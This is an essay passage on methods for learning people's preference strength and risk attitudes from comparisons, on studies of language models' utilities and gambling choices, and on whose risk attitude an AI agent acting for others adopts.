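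The result on averages is consistent with the earlier example, in which no method could tell two populations apart from single comparisons. Those populations differed in how intensely a minority objected, whereas Ge and colleagues give everyone weights of the same overall size. Their method therefore recovers how much a person cares about detail relative to politeness, but not whether one person cares more about everything than another does. It also requires that the developer be able to ask about any trade-off between features.

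Another option is to ask people which of three responses is best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that utilities across people follow a multivariate normal distribution, and show that pairwise choices can't reveal how the utilities of different responses are correlated. Suppose answers A, B and C each beat each of the others half the time. If A and B are close paraphrases, about half of people will like C best, but if tastes for the three are unrelated, only a third will. They also prove that best-of-three choices identify both the average utilities and their correlations, apart from a common zero and unit. The method could still miss a small minority with a severe objection, because such a minority doesn't fit a normal distribution.

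Response times offer a third kind of evidence. In the model used by *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, choice frequencies depend only on the utility gap multiplied by the threshold, which is the amount of evidence a person waits for before choosing. A person with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, as does a person with a gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. The second person takes four times as long on average, so response times can distinguish the two cases. The method assumes that all annotators share one threshold. If they don't, a careful annotator's slowness can look like a weak preference.

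The paper tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then tried to recover that average from anonymous choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the estimates scored about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone. The gain is small, and the average they were trying to recover came from Bradley–Terry fits to choices, so the test doesn't show that fast answers reflect strong feelings.

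Like prices, all three methods can recover some form of strength of preference if their assumptions hold. But they can reveal attitudes to risk only if people compare lotteries rather than sure outcomes.

| Question | What it can identify | Main assumptions | Attitudes to risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison | The spread of tastes | Utility is a weighted sum of features, and everyone's weights have the same overall size | Only if the options are lotteries |
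| Best of three | Average utilities and their correlations | Utilities are normally distributed | Only if the options are lotteries |
| One comparison with response time | Average strength of preference | Everyone shares a threshold | Only if the options are lotteries |
| One standard gamble per person, with varied odds | The spread of switching points | Everyone follows expected utility without errors | Yes, within expected utility |
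| Both Allais choices from each person | Who violates independence | Errors are rare, or people repeat the choices | Yes |

The fourth method needs little data from each person. Suppose half of a population is like Maya and half is like Tom, and each person chooses once between the middling outcome and a gamble. Nobody takes gambles with less than a 50% chance of the good outcome, half take those between 50% and 90%, and everyone takes those above 90%. These shares reveal both switching points but not whether anyone violates independence, so in the last method, each person makes two linked choices.

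### Do utilities for sure outcomes predict choices between lotteries?

If utilities fitted to ordinary comparisons predicted choices between lotteries, developers could avoid asking about risk. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction on 23 language models. They used 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then estimated an average utility and a spread for each outcome from the answers.

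They then used the models' preferences to estimate the utility of lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. For example, if a model assigns a utility of 1 to $100 and −1 to nothing, the lottery's utility should be 0. The average error was smaller in larger models, including for events with no stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates. For these events, the correlation between the error and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about −0.68.

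Comparing lotteries directly tests whether ordinary comparisons predict choices under risk, because fitting utilities to sure outcomes doesn't force a lottery's utility to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. But a small average error can hide large errors on lotteries with rare disasters. High accuracy on more comparisons of sure outcomes would not answer the question either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of such comparisons across seven models, yet the paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

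Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models on gambles with even odds. In one test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. A model that chooses by average payoff switches between 9 and 10 sure tokens, which the researchers record as about 9.5. Successive OpenAI models generally moved towards this point and became less sensitive to details such as option order and answer format. The researchers suspect that newer models calculate the average. If so, their consistency reflects a method of calculation more than an attitude to risk, and it would be a mistake to expect the same consistency from people.

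The calculation also didn't carry over to every gamble. When the average prize rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Opus 5 applied for risk grew from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from zero to about 8%. The study used only even odds, so it can't show how models treat a 1% chance of disaster. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) argues that a fitted utility function must predict a model's choices well before anyone uses it to describe the model's attitude to risk.

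The experiment by Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker described earlier suggests that such a test should allow for people weighting probabilities unevenly. The test could estimate a person's utilities from their comparisons of sure outcomes, then predict their choices between new lotteries with and without probability weighting. Some of these lotteries could include small chances of severe harm. If only the predictions with weighting were accurate, comparisons of sure outcomes would not be enough, because the weights have to be estimated from choices under risk.

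### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who agree on how good two restaurants are. Nate would risk a 50% chance of being turned away from the better one, while Kate would rather book the other. An AI assistant can reasonably copy each person's attitude to risk, because that person bears most of the consequences. But if the robot's owner is happy to take risks to save time, pedestrians suffer the collisions, and a learner that copies the owner's choices perfectly will impose the owner's attitude to risk on them.

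Responsibility for harm depends partly on who supervises the system. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two car crashes in 2016. In the first, a Tesla driver had been told to supervise the car and so could be accountable. In the second, Google monitored its own self-driving car and the passenger could not intervene, so Google bore at least part of the responsibility. But assigning responsibility doesn't determine how much risk the car should have taken, because a company can accept full liability and still expose pedestrians to more danger than they would agree to.

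Language models already differ in how they take risks for others, and a model will have some attitude to other people's risks even if its developer never considers the question. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for a person. Five distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for anyone else. Kimi K3 switched to the sure option at 7.76 tokens for a person and 9.60 for itself, while GPT-5.6 switched at 9.50 for both.

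It is often unclear whether an artificial agent acts for its individual users or for the designers and regulators behind it. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem. Whom the agent acts for affects whether a designer should consider each choice separately or all of them together. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) presents Thoma's example of self-driving cars. The behaviour of other cars is fixed from one passenger's perspective, but a designer taking the aggregate perspective can ask which driving styles would be safest for everybody.

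The perspective matters even if the choices don't affect each other. A cautious person may refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. But 10,000 independent bets like this gain $50,000 on average, and the chance of an overall loss is about one in a million. A company that makes one such bet for each of 10,000 customers can be almost certain of an overall gain. About half of the customers still lose $100, and the overall gain doesn't compensate them unless the company shares it.

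The aggregate view is therefore a weak reason to override people's caution when individuals bear their own losses. But Cibinel shows that following everyone's attitude to risk can conflict with judging outcomes by welfare alone. A reasonable compromise is what Clatterbuck and colleagues call deference with guardrails, in which the system copies its user's attitude to risk only within limits that others set. For risks to bystanders, those limits should reflect the bystanders' own choices. In the robot's case, the developer would have to show the lotteries to pedestrians as well as to the owner.
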